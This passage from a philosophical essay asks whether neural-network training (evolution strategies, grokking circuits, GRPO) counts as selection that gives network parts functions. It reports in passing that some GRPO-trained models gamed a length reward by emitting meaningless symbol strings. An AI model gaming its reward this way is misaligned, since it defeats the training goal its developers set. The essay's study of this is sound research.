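If the mutations have a variance of 0.0001, a constant step size requires noise with the same variance, and a step size that falls by 0.0001 requires noise with a variance of 0.0002. Because a variance cannot be negative, the step size can never rise by more than 0.0001 from one step to the next. The theorem also requires the loss to be close to a simple curve across the group's range, and the group's variance to be small compared with how sharply the loss curves. After the first step, the step size must also not depend on the slope at the current point.

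Under these conditions, Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which trains on random batches of data, simulates the evolution of one line of descent. Many such runs, weighted by how many offspring each line would have, reconstruct the history of the whole population.

Common training methods fail this condition. Engineers usually lower the step size as training goes on, and meeting the condition then requires added noise that ordinary training does not include. Adam, a very widely used variant of gradient descent, also fails because it keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move the weights in that direction even where the current slope is zero. In an evolving population, by contrast, only drift can move the average when no variant does better than another.

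Grimmer therefore changes Adam so that past progress in a direction increases the group's variance in that direction. This speeds up selection if there is a slope and otherwise has no effect. He also makes the scaling of each step depend only on earlier gradients. Frank's law is much less restrictive, since it covers unmodified Adam by counting momentum as bias.

### Language models and their mutated copies

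Until recently, few researchers thought random mutation could train a network with billions of weights, because there are so many directions to search. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune language models with half a billion to eight billion weights. To fine-tune a model is to train it further after it has learned from a large body of text.

Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores their answers. It then multiplies each copy's noise by a positive or negative factor, depending on how far that copy scored above or below the others, averages the results, and adds a fraction of that average to the original weights.

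Qiu and colleagues compared this with two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each of some of the models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best gradient method | Evolution strategies |
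|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Some of the models trained with GRPO learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. The models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty. At about the same reward, their outputs differed from the original model's only about half as much as the GRPO models' outputs did, by the researchers' measure.

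These results show that training with a population can produce a different network, but they do not isolate selection as the reason. The reinforcement learning methods introduce randomness each time the model chooses a word, while evolution strategies introduce it in the weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest this makes the results of evolution strategies less erratic. They also note that their method favors weights when nearby weights perform well too, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights is favored little. They say their explanation still needs direct evidence.

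Evolution strategies can also use scores that are awkward for ordinary gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train models to report whether they know an answer. The score depends on how a model's answers relate to its separate reports about them, whereas standard gradient training works on individual examples. Evolution strategies need only an overall score for each copy of the model they test.

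Evolution strategies are less clearly selection in the sense that matters for functions. The 30 copies exist and face the same task, but none survives. A copy that scores badly also influences the next model, because the program moves the weights in the direction opposite to that copy's noise. With mutants at 0.8 and 1.2, the first's low score would raise the weight as much as the second's high score, and the weight might end up at 1.1, which neither mutant had. An animal that dies without offspring has no comparable influence on the next generation.

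The copies therefore serve partly as rivals and partly as measurements. A program could use them only as measurements by testing weights of 0.999 and 1.001, calculating the slope from the two losses, and discarding both weights. One variant would have done better, but neither would have left a descendant or outlasted the other, so creating variants is not enough for selection. Kucharavy and colleagues' program is a clearer case of selection because the winning mutant becomes the next parent.

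### When the equations agree and the histories do not

Someone who thinks gradient descent and selection are one kind of process can argue that the materials should not matter. In both, how far a weight moves depends on how it affects success, and the same equations describe the movement. Grimmer holds that evolution can occur in any medium with inheritance, variation and differential reproduction or persistence. This is plausible for Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. The copying and the failures really happen inside the computer, so Avida is an example of selection as well as a model of it.

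A run of gradient descent that meets Grimmer's noise condition, by contrast, keeps track of one set of weights and a step size. It calculates where selection would have moved a group's average without creating the group's members. Similarly, a biologist might calculate how selection will change the average beak length in a population of finches by next year, but the calculated number doesn't itself undergo selection, however accurate it is. Adding the right amount of noise makes the simulation a better description of one line of descent, but it doesn't create the competing lines.

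This difference is decisive for theories that tie functions to selection, because on these theories a thing's function depends on what actually happened. A heart that came together by pure chance would have no function, even if it were identical to a normal one. A defender who accepts this cannot argue that, because random mutation could have led to the same weights, a part of AlexNet has a function. The results of Whitelam and colleagues and of Kucharavy and colleagues show only that a different history could have had the same outcome.

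In both histories, though, the weight rises because raising the output reduces the error. Gradient descent raises the weight from 1 to 1.2 using a slope of −4, which reflects how the existing network's output affects its loss. Shea's learning condition requires this kind of dependence on outcomes, but it does not require that any alternative have failed.

A theory that does require failed alternatives has the uncomfortable consequence that a curve detector could have a function in a network trained by mutation but not in a network with exactly the same weights trained by gradient descent. Defenders of historical theories already accept a similar consequence for the chance-made heart. But that heart's pumping had nothing to do with how it came to exist, whereas both curve detectors exist because detecting curves reduced errors. Anyone who thinks the two detectors should have the same function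 has a reason to prefer Shea's theory or Butlin's, on which learning can be enough to give something a function.

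## Rival circuits inside one network learning modular addition

On Garson's theory, AlexNet's parts have functions only if they competed with one another. The best-studied place to look for such competition is a much smaller network that learns modular addition. Researchers know in unusual detail how it does this, and during training it seems to replace one circuit (a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation) with another.

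### A network that memorizes before it adds

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71. The ordinary sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each training step used all the pairs in that 30 percent. The network soon answered those pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. Around step 10,000, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking."

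The finished network does not look answers up. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and finds the number that matches the total. It does this on five circles at once, which differ in how far apart they place neighboring numbers. For inputs a and b, each possible answer c gets a score of roughly this form:

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

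Every cosine is 1 for the right answer, so if all five counted equally, it would score 5, and an answer too high by 1 would score about −2. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent.

Once they knew the finished method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. Their "restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it measures how well the general method works alone. Their "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the memorized answers work alone. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

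| Measure | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen pairs | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network still answers the training pairs correctly, but it relies less and less on memorized answers and more and more on a general method. The two methods coexist for thousands of steps. The network succeeds on unseen pairs only later because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorized solution interferes with the general method until training has removed most of it.

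### Weight decay and the idle weight

The fading depends on weight decay, a rule that in this experiment shrank every weight by 0.1 percent at each step. A weight with no effect on the output would therefore halve about every 700 steps, and after 10,000 steps it would be less than a ten-thousandth of its original size.

A useful weight keeps most of its value despite decay. With the loss (w − 3)² again, a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 2 percent per step, the weight settles at about 2.73 instead of 3. There, the loss gradient raises it by about 0.055 at each step, and decay lowers it by the same amount. Under the same decay, an idle weight that started at 1 would fall to 0.13 within 100 steps.

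Weight decay helps distinguish AlexNet's useful weights from its silent ones, since under plain gradient descent both can have a slope of zero. With weight decay, a useful weight still has a slope and would start to shrink if it stopped affecting the output. This is very close to what Butlin means by a feature that training stabilizes because of what it does.

Weight decay alone is not enough for Garson, though, because it acts on weights as waves act on rocks on a beach. A useful weight lasts and an idle one doesn't, but neither affects what happens to the other.

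### How one circuit can starve another

Two circuits that answer the same question do affect each other. Suppose the correct output is 3, a memorizing weight m adds m to the output, and a general weight g adds 2g, because the general method gets more output from a weight of the same size. The loss is (m + 2g − 3)², the step size is 0.05, and the decay is 2 percent. The weights settle at these values:

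| Condition | m | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| g held at zero | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| m held at zero | 0 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Both free to change | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.88 |

Each weight ends up smaller when the other is present. The memorizing weight, m, loses most of its size because the general weight, g, has removed most of the error that counteracted m's decay. If someone held g at zero, m would grow back to 2.5, much as the weaker axon in the mouse muscle spread once the stronger one was gone.

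Without decay, the outcome would depend on which weight grew first. If m grew to 3 while g was still zero, no error would be left, so g would never start to grow.

The two weights compete for the remaining error. The decay rule doesn't make them rivals, because each loses 2 percent of its own size regardless of the other's size. They also have no fixed total to share, unlike the connections in brain models that hold the total strength of a neuron's connections constant. The arithmetic is messier in the real network, partly because the program used a version of Adam, which rescales the steps for each weight.

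Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that something like this happens in the real network. They call a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. A memorizing circuit must store something for nearly every new training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit handles new pairs without changing. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical number of pairs, but it takes longer to form, so the network memorizes first.

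To test the first part of this, they trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. Networks that memorized needed larger weights to produce the same output when there were more pairs to learn, while networks that used the general method needed weights of about the same size regardless of the number of pairs.

### Making the network forget how to add

The theory also made a surprising prediction. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add from the full set of pairs and went on training them on a small part of that set. These networks saw no new examples, and their general circuit still answered all the remaining ones correctly. Yet when the smaller set was well below the critical size, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the other pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The drop was about the same whatever the strength of the decay.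 (In the two-weight example, too, changing the decay changes both weights but not the ratio between them.)

This is the best evidence that the circuits compete. The general circuit declined because the memorizing circuit had become more efficient. The general circuit was no worse at the task than before, and the single-circuit tests suggest that it was no less efficient either. Its decline would be hard to explain if what happened to each circuit depended only on that circuit's own performance and efficiency.

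Two results suggest that the memorized answers would not have faded without a rival, whereas a closed eye's connections might have withered from disuse alone. Varma and colleagues assigned random answers to the pairs, which left no general method to find, so the networks could only memorize. The memorized answers survived the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on only 10 or 20 percent of the real pairs had still not generalized after 40,000 steps.

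These runs serve the same purpose as the kittens with both eyes closed, but they are a less exact control. Closing the second eye too doesn't change the input to the first eye's connections, whereas using random answers or a smaller training set also changes what the memorizing circuit has to store.

Evenly matched circuits can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on training sets near the critical size, and at least six ended up with partial success on unseen pairs. This is consistent with their proof that, in a simplified model, the less efficient circuit may either vanish or survive in a weaker form.

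Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned the general method without weight decay or a similar constraint, but other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends to favor solutions with small weights. If they are right, circuits could also compete in networks trained without weight decay, though perhaps more slowly.

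### Six or eight units out of a thousand

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, also describe grokking as competition, but their evidence is weaker. Their network has 1,000 units in its middle layer. It receives 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to output the product of three of them, with no indication of which three. To see which units matter at a given time, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the network's answers changed.

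Early in training, the network needed a large share of its units. After it had learned to generalize, it needed only six units in three of the runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these units had grown rapidly just before the change, while those of most other units shrank toward zero.

Competition would produce this pattern, but weight decay would also shrink any unit that had stopped being useful, whatever the successful units were doing. The case may be like Garson's two separate pairs of neurons. To show that the growth of the few successful units caused the others to decline, Merrill and colleagues would have had to intervene in the training, for example by blocking the successful units.

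### Removing rivals before training

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) did intervene, and the rivals were the circles themselves. They used addition modulo 59, which has 29 possible circles. An untrained network's random weights contain a faint trace of every circle, and usually only three to five remain after training. Without weight decay, all 29 survived and the network failed to generalize.

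When the researchers made a circle's trace much stronger than the rest before training, that circle nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, the circle rarely did. This shows that starting strength affects whether a circle survives, but not that one circle's success harms another's.

They came closer to showing that by erasing circles. When they left only the circle that would normally have finished strongest, some of the erased ones grew back during training, and the network ended up with four. When they left the top two, the network learned the task well with just those. When they left two chosen at random, at least three were present at the end. Whether an erased circle grew back therefore seems to have depended on how well the remaining ones could do the task. In much the same way, the mouse axon returned to the muscle only after its competitor had gone.

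The circles also complement each other. In a trained network, one circle alone could not solve the task, two still left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. Ding and colleagues fitted equations based on ecologists' predator-prey models to the growth of the circles, and found that some pairs seemed to compete and others to cooperate. Those equations only describe how the circles changed together, so they are weaker evidence than the erasures.

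### Freezing half a network

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a similar mixture of competition and help in a different task. Their two-layer transformer is given two handwritten characters, each with a label, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two, and has to give the third character's label. It can find the matching character and copy its label, or it can learn during training which label goes with that kind of character and pick that label from the two shown.

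Singh and colleagues told these strategies apart by swapping the two labels. After the swap, a network that matches characters gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. The network mostly matched characters early in training and mostly relied on memory later.

The two strategies share the second layer and differ in the first. When the researchers froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's strategy stopped changing. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, the strategy barely changed, except in versions from the very start of training.

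In the most useful experiment, a network was trained first on examples that only memory could solve, then on ordinary examples that either memory or the matching strategy could solve. The matching strategy appeared for a while if the switch came early, but never appeared if memory was already fully established. The ordinary examples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what was already in the network. Similarly, when a kitten has one eye closed, the open eye takes over cells that the closed eye would otherwise have kept.

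The memory strategy also helped the matching strategy to develop. A new network learned very slowly on examples that only matching could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a frozen second layer from a network that had come to rely on memory. This is consistent with Garson's theory, which allows the members of a population to help one another as well as compete.

The two strategies also share the first layer's attention, a more concrete resource than leftover error. The layer consists of eight attention heads, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions. The heads attend to the previous item to match characters and to their own position for the memory strategy, so more attention to one leaves less for the other.

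The same heads that served the first strategy later serve the second. Training gave them a new role rather than eliminating some and keeping others. In Lewontin's terms, the group changed because its members did. A defender of selection would have to say that the strategies competed for the heads.

### Where one circuit ends and another begins

The hardest question in this case is whether a strategy or circuit is definite enough to be a competitor. An axon has a membrane, so its boundary is visible under a microscope, but both circuits in the addition network are spread over many of the same weights.

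Two circuits can share weights and still have separate functions, just as hearts and lungs do even though they depend on many of the same genes. A better test than shared weights is whether researchers can remove one circuit and leave the other working. The general circuit passes this test, since the network does better when researchers remove everything else from its output, and much worse when they remove the circuit's frequencies.

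The memorizing circuit is much less well defined. Varma and colleagues say they don't understand how it works, so they measure it by subtracting the general circuit's contribution and attributing the rest to memorization. They warn that this tends to overestimate the general circuit. The rest may also include more than one circuit. Merrill and colleagues found that networks learning addition did better than chance on unseen pairs well before they generalized, apparently because they had learned that a + b equals b + a. Varma and colleagues therefore recognize at least two kinds of memorization.

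The number of general circuits is also unclear. Each of the five circles could count as one, as Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest, or all five could count as parts of one. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks can learn modular addition in either of two ways, one that resembles reading a clock and another that researchers have named the "Pizza" algorithm. If each circle is a unit, the competition has at least 29 members, some of which depend on each other. If the whole method is the unit, the competition has only two members, and any effect between them gives a linkage of 1.

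Hindsight makes this worse because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive their measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Networks with different random starting weights settle on different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues trace frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 back to the start of training, they are following the frequencies their network ended up using, and little may have distinguished them from many others early on.

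Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they can define all 29 circles mathematically before training starts. But any list of numbers, even a random one, can be broken down into frequencies, so finding a trace of each circle in an untrained network does not show that the network contains 29 small circuits that do addition. And a circle that the researchers had erased completely could still grow back, whereas an extinct species does not return when its food becomes available again.

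So training builds the general circuit more than it finds it. On Garson's theory, the circuit can still gain a function if it later outlasts a rival. The two solutions coexist from about step 1,400 to step 9,400, long enough for one to displace the other. But as with the parts of AlexNet, this explains why the general circuit stayed, not how it first arose.

### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed an idea that sounds even more like selection. They suggested that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks, which they called "winning tickets," that could learn the task about as well on their own. To find one, they train the whole network, remove the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again.

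Here the engineer selects connections by pruning. All the connections remained when the first round of training ended, and a program then removed some by a rule. If the rule is to keep the largest fifth, the connections do compete for places, but only after gradient descent has finished. A connection in the pruned network could have a function because it survived the pruning, but that explanation would not apply to the many networks that nobody prunes.

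### What the general circuit would be for

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the modular addition network only to answer the charge that language models merely memorize. It would have been a better example for their other claim, that training is a form of artificial selection, because the network keeps the general circuit and largely loses the memorized answers. The network returns to memorization on smaller training sets, which is good evidence that each circuit's success harms the other's.

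The two circuits also come close to meeting Garson's revised definition of a population. Both turn pairs of numbers into answers, so they are plausibly of the same type. Error can be called a resource, though this may seem odd, because each circuit uses some of it up and leaves less to sustain the other.

If the general circuit has a function on this theory, it has one because it persisted through training by answering the training pairs correctly with small weights. Its success on unseen pairs cannot explain why it persisted, since those pairs were not used in training. The circuit could keep its weights small because it uses one method for every pair, whereas the memorizing circuit has to store the answers separately. It is therefore reasonable to say that the general circuit's function is to add modulo 113, and that it performs the same function when it gets an unseen pair right. By the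 same reasoning, when a smaller training set lets the memorizing circuit persist instead, that circuit gains the function of giving the answers it has stored.

The circuits do not reproduce, so they do not have functions on Buller's strong theory, and their competition is not selection on Kingsbury's definition. Their competition also does not show that the parts of larger networks have functions on Garson's theory. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic network to contain many circuits that each contribute something different, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic in a language model, and such circuits need not be rivals. AlexNet's training included weight decay, so its parts had to keep reducing the loss to last. But one of its curve detectors would have a function on Garson's theory only if the network had also contained another way of doing the same job, which shrank because the curve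 detector grew.

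## Reinforcement learning that compares sampled answers

Companies improve language models at mathematics and programming with a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. This is still gradient descent on a single network, but each answer now competes with other answers that the network actually produced. These answers are also easy to count, whereas it is hard to say where one circuit in a network ends and another begins.

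### Scoring answers against their group

A policy gives the probability of each output a system could produce in a given situation. For a language model, it includes the probability of every answer the model could write to a question. A common way to train a policy is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of an early version, R1-Zero. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules then checked whether each answer reached the right final result or, for code, passed its tests, and whether it followed the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

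The program turns each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the other scores for the same question:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program then changes the weights as follows:

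change in weights = step size × group average of (advantage × gradient of the log of the answer's probability)

The gradient here lists, for each weight, how fast the logarithm of an answer's probability would rise as that weight increased. A positive advantage therefore moves the weights to make the answer more probable, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The full method also limits how far one round of updates can change an answer's probability and penalizes the model for departing from an earlier copy of itself.

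Training favors a right answer more strongly when fewer of the other answers are right. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, but if 12 are right, each of them has an advantage of 0.58. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the comparison changes nothing. The advantage resembles relative fitness in Frank's formula, which also measures success against the average.

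Next-word pretraining makes the next word in the text more probable whether or not the network would ever have produced it, so it involves no such trial. Under GRPO, the program may have the correct final answer, but the model must write a successful solution itself before training can strengthen it, just as the pigeon had to peck the button by chance.

### Whether the answers are rivals

The 16 answers meet the conditions of Buller's strong theory that AlexNet did not. They are real variants, they respond to the same question and are scored by the same rules, and the correct ones are reinforced because they are correct.

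The sampled answers also seem to meet Garson's requirement that rivals affect one another through a shared resource. The probabilities of all possible answers add to one, so when one answer becomes more probable, others must become less so. This is like the brain models in which a neuron's connections share a fixed total strength.

However, networks trained without reinforcement learning also have a fixed total. AlexNet's probabilities for its 1,000 labels add up to one, and so do a language model's probabilities for the next word during pretraining. If a fixed total were enough for competition, every network of this kind would have competing outputs. GRPO differs in that the model produces some of the competing answers, and their success or failure determines which ones gain probability.

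The program discards each answer after using its score, but the model's tendency to write answers of a certain kind lasts. Garson's suggestion about the pigeon, that learning retains one disposition over another, therefore fits this case well. Kingsbury's account would also require later answers to descend from earlier ones, and whether they do is as unclear here as it was for pecks.

It is also not obvious what is competing. A long answer almost never recurs word for word, so the competitors must be broader tendencies, such as a tendency to use a particular method. Two of the 16 answers may use the same method and differ only in a careless mistake.

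### How closely the arithmetic matches natural selection

The replicator equation describes how natural selection changes the makeup of a population when there is no mutation and chance plays no part:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

Suppose a model can give only two answers. The first has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, and the second has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0. If we treat an answer's probability as a type's share of a population and its reward as fitness, the average fitness is 0.2, and the first answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

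A network's policy changes less directly, because the network computes a number for each answer and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If the numbers are a and b, the first answer's probability is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The slope of the average reward is 0.16 with respect to a and −0.16 with respect to b, so gradient training increases a − b at a rate of 0.32. At this point, the first answer's probability rises by 0.16 per unit increase in a − b, so it rises at a rate of 0.16 × 0.32 = 0.0512.

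The direction is the same as under the replicator equation, but the rate is less than a third as high. The proportional difference is much larger for rare answers. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01, the replicator equation raises it at a rate of 0.0099 and the plain gradient at only about 0.0002. GRPO partly makes up for this when it divides by the standard deviation. In the first example the standard deviation is 0.4, so with a very large group the rate would be 0.0512 / 0.4 = 0.128.

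The natural gradient method matches the replicator equation exactly. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than a and b, by dividing the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to a and b. In the example, the slope for the gap and the Fisher information are both 0.16, so the gap grows at a rate of 1 and the first answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.16.

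In Otwinowski and LaMont's result, selection follows the natural gradient. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, point out that not every version of the replicator equation follows a gradient. When each type's success depends on which others are common, as in rock-paper-scissors, the types' shares can cycle instead of following a gradient. This exception doesn't apply to a mathematics question whose answers have fixed rewards.

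With three answers, the plain gradient can even move an answer in the wrong direction. Suppose one answer is right and two are wrong:

| Answer | Probability | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate under the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | +0.16 | +0.046 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.7 | −0.14 | −0.050 |
| Rare wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.02 | +0.005 |

The rare wrong answer becomes more probable because the update lowers the probability of the common one much more, and some of that probability shifts to the rare one. An answer can therefore spread for a while without ever succeeding, so spreading is not enough to give it a function.

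These differences from the equations of evolution don't decide whether GRPO is selection, because a run of gradient descent can match the equations without any competing variants. On a historical theory, it matters more that the model wrote competing answers and that their scores affected what it wrote later.

### Whether training amplifies old answers or produces new ones

If this training is selection, we can ask where the variants come from. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly without mentioning functions. They disagree over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it has.

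In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by letting each try a problem many times. A model that rarely solves a problem will probably fail on one attempt but may succeed at least once in 256. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved.

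| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was much more reliable, but with enough attempts the original solved slightly more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more probable without adding new ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 that it usually got wrong. It produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of these, so its successes were not just lucky guesses. It would also have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, but this was tested on only two problems.

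Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, looked at which questions a model started or stopped solving after training, since the total solved can hide both changes. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Wu and colleagues also note that softmax gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. Strictly speaking, then, no answer is new, so it is more useful to ask whether an answer is probable enough to turn up in practice.

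Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that an overall decline can hide real gains. Their original model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 70 of these, and after twenty it solved 38. By then it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before. Some of the gains are probably luck, since a model with a tiny chance of success may fail 256 times and then succeed once. Of the 70 newly solved problems, the model solved only 27 more than once and only three at least five times.

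Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers had failed. The model would have learned nothing from these answers under ordinary GRPO, because all eight had the same score, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty instead. On two harder sets of problems, the trained model solved more in 256 attempts than the original did.

This is better evidence that training can extend what a model can do, but it is an odd kind of selection. Training made the failed answers less probable without favoring any tested answer, and answers the model had not tried became more probable as a result. These untried answers had not yet had any effects that could explain the increase. On a selected effects theory, they could get a function only later, if the model wrote them and they succeeded.

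The outcome also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both their one-attempt and 32-attempt scores. When the models had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made them more reliable.

In a more controlled experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic with invented names for numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Some versions of the model learned only to work forward through the steps, some learned only to work backward, and some learned both methods and chose between them at random. The researchers then trained all versions by reinforcement learning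 on longer problems. The forward-only versions reached about 60 percent accuracy and the backward-only versions about 50 percent, while those that had learned both methods reached at least 95 percent.

Most of this improvement came from using the right method for each kind of problem, and a smaller part from carrying out the methods more accurately. The researchers saw no new methods emerge. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, but that accuracy on problems requiring a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

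Amplification supports calling the process selection because it changes how common existing variants are. In the arithmetic experiment, two methods coexisted, and the more successful one displaced the other on each kind of problem. On Garson's theory, the tendency to work backward when the starting number is missing could therefore have the function of producing right answers to such problems.

The loss of rare solutions is also consistent with selection, because evolution loses useful variants too. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, there is a 92 percent chance that eight attempts will all fail, and training may then strengthen something else. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies rarely solved problems as most at risk for this reason. Otwinowski and LaMont mention a standard evolutionary model in which a new genotype with a 1 percent advantage dies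 out 99 percent of the time.

If training does produce new solutions, they could arise in two ways. The model might write one by chance, and training might then make it more common because it succeeded, which is ordinary selection on a rare variant. Or training on other answers might change weights that they share with the new solution, making it probable before the model has ever written it. Selection among the other answers would then explain why the solution first appeared, but the solution's own past success would not. Either process could help a trained model solve more problems, so the number of new successes cannot show how much of the change was selection.

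Some training extends a model's abilities without this kind of selection. In distillation, a model learns to predict text written by a stronger model, which supplies the new solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised a model's score however many attempts it was allowed. All of these comparisons used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most were much smaller, so they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to the largest models.

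### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin distinguishes these kinds of training differently. He thinks only a process like reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals as well as giving its parts functions. In his sense, a system with a goal is an agent, though it need not have anything in mind.

His main comparison is between AlexNet and DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. Unlike AlexNet's labels, DQN's moves affect its next input, because they change what appears on the screen. DQN also doesn't get the correct answer, only the change in the score. It therefore has to learn which moves lead to high scores later. It keeps an estimate of the total reward that each move will bring, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

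error = reward + discount × estimated value of the best next move − current estimate

Suppose picking up a key earns no points but lets the player open a door worth 10. DQN has already learned the door's value but estimates the key's value at 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for picking up the key rises, and DQN comes to pick up the key because doing so lets it open the door later.

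Butlin argues that a system has a goal only if it came to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how those outputs contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't meet this condition, because its choices never change the situation it faces next.

Language models trained with GRPO are a useful test of this condition. If we count each whole answer as one output, the model resembles the slot-machine program, since its answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. But the model writes an answer one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The final score affects the probability of every word that led to it. An early remark such as "let me check this" can become more common because it tends to lead to a right answer.

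On this description, the training meets Butlin's condition. He allows that a system can have goals without representing where each action leads, as long as the rewards that follow an action affect whether the system repeats it. He also says that a language model could choose words for the sake of later ones only if its training let its outputs affect its inputs and it could evaluate whole sequences. GRPO lets the model's outputs affect its inputs, and the scoring program evaluates whole sequences during training.

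Whether the model has a goal then seems to depend on whether we count words or whole answers as its outputs. A good reason to count words is that the model computes them one at a time and takes the earlier ones as input. But a model trained by GRPO to give one-word answers would have no goals on Butlin's account, even though it had sampled rival answers and learned from their success. His condition for goals is therefore separate from the conditions for selection, and the slot-machine program can likewise learn from competing choices without having a goal.

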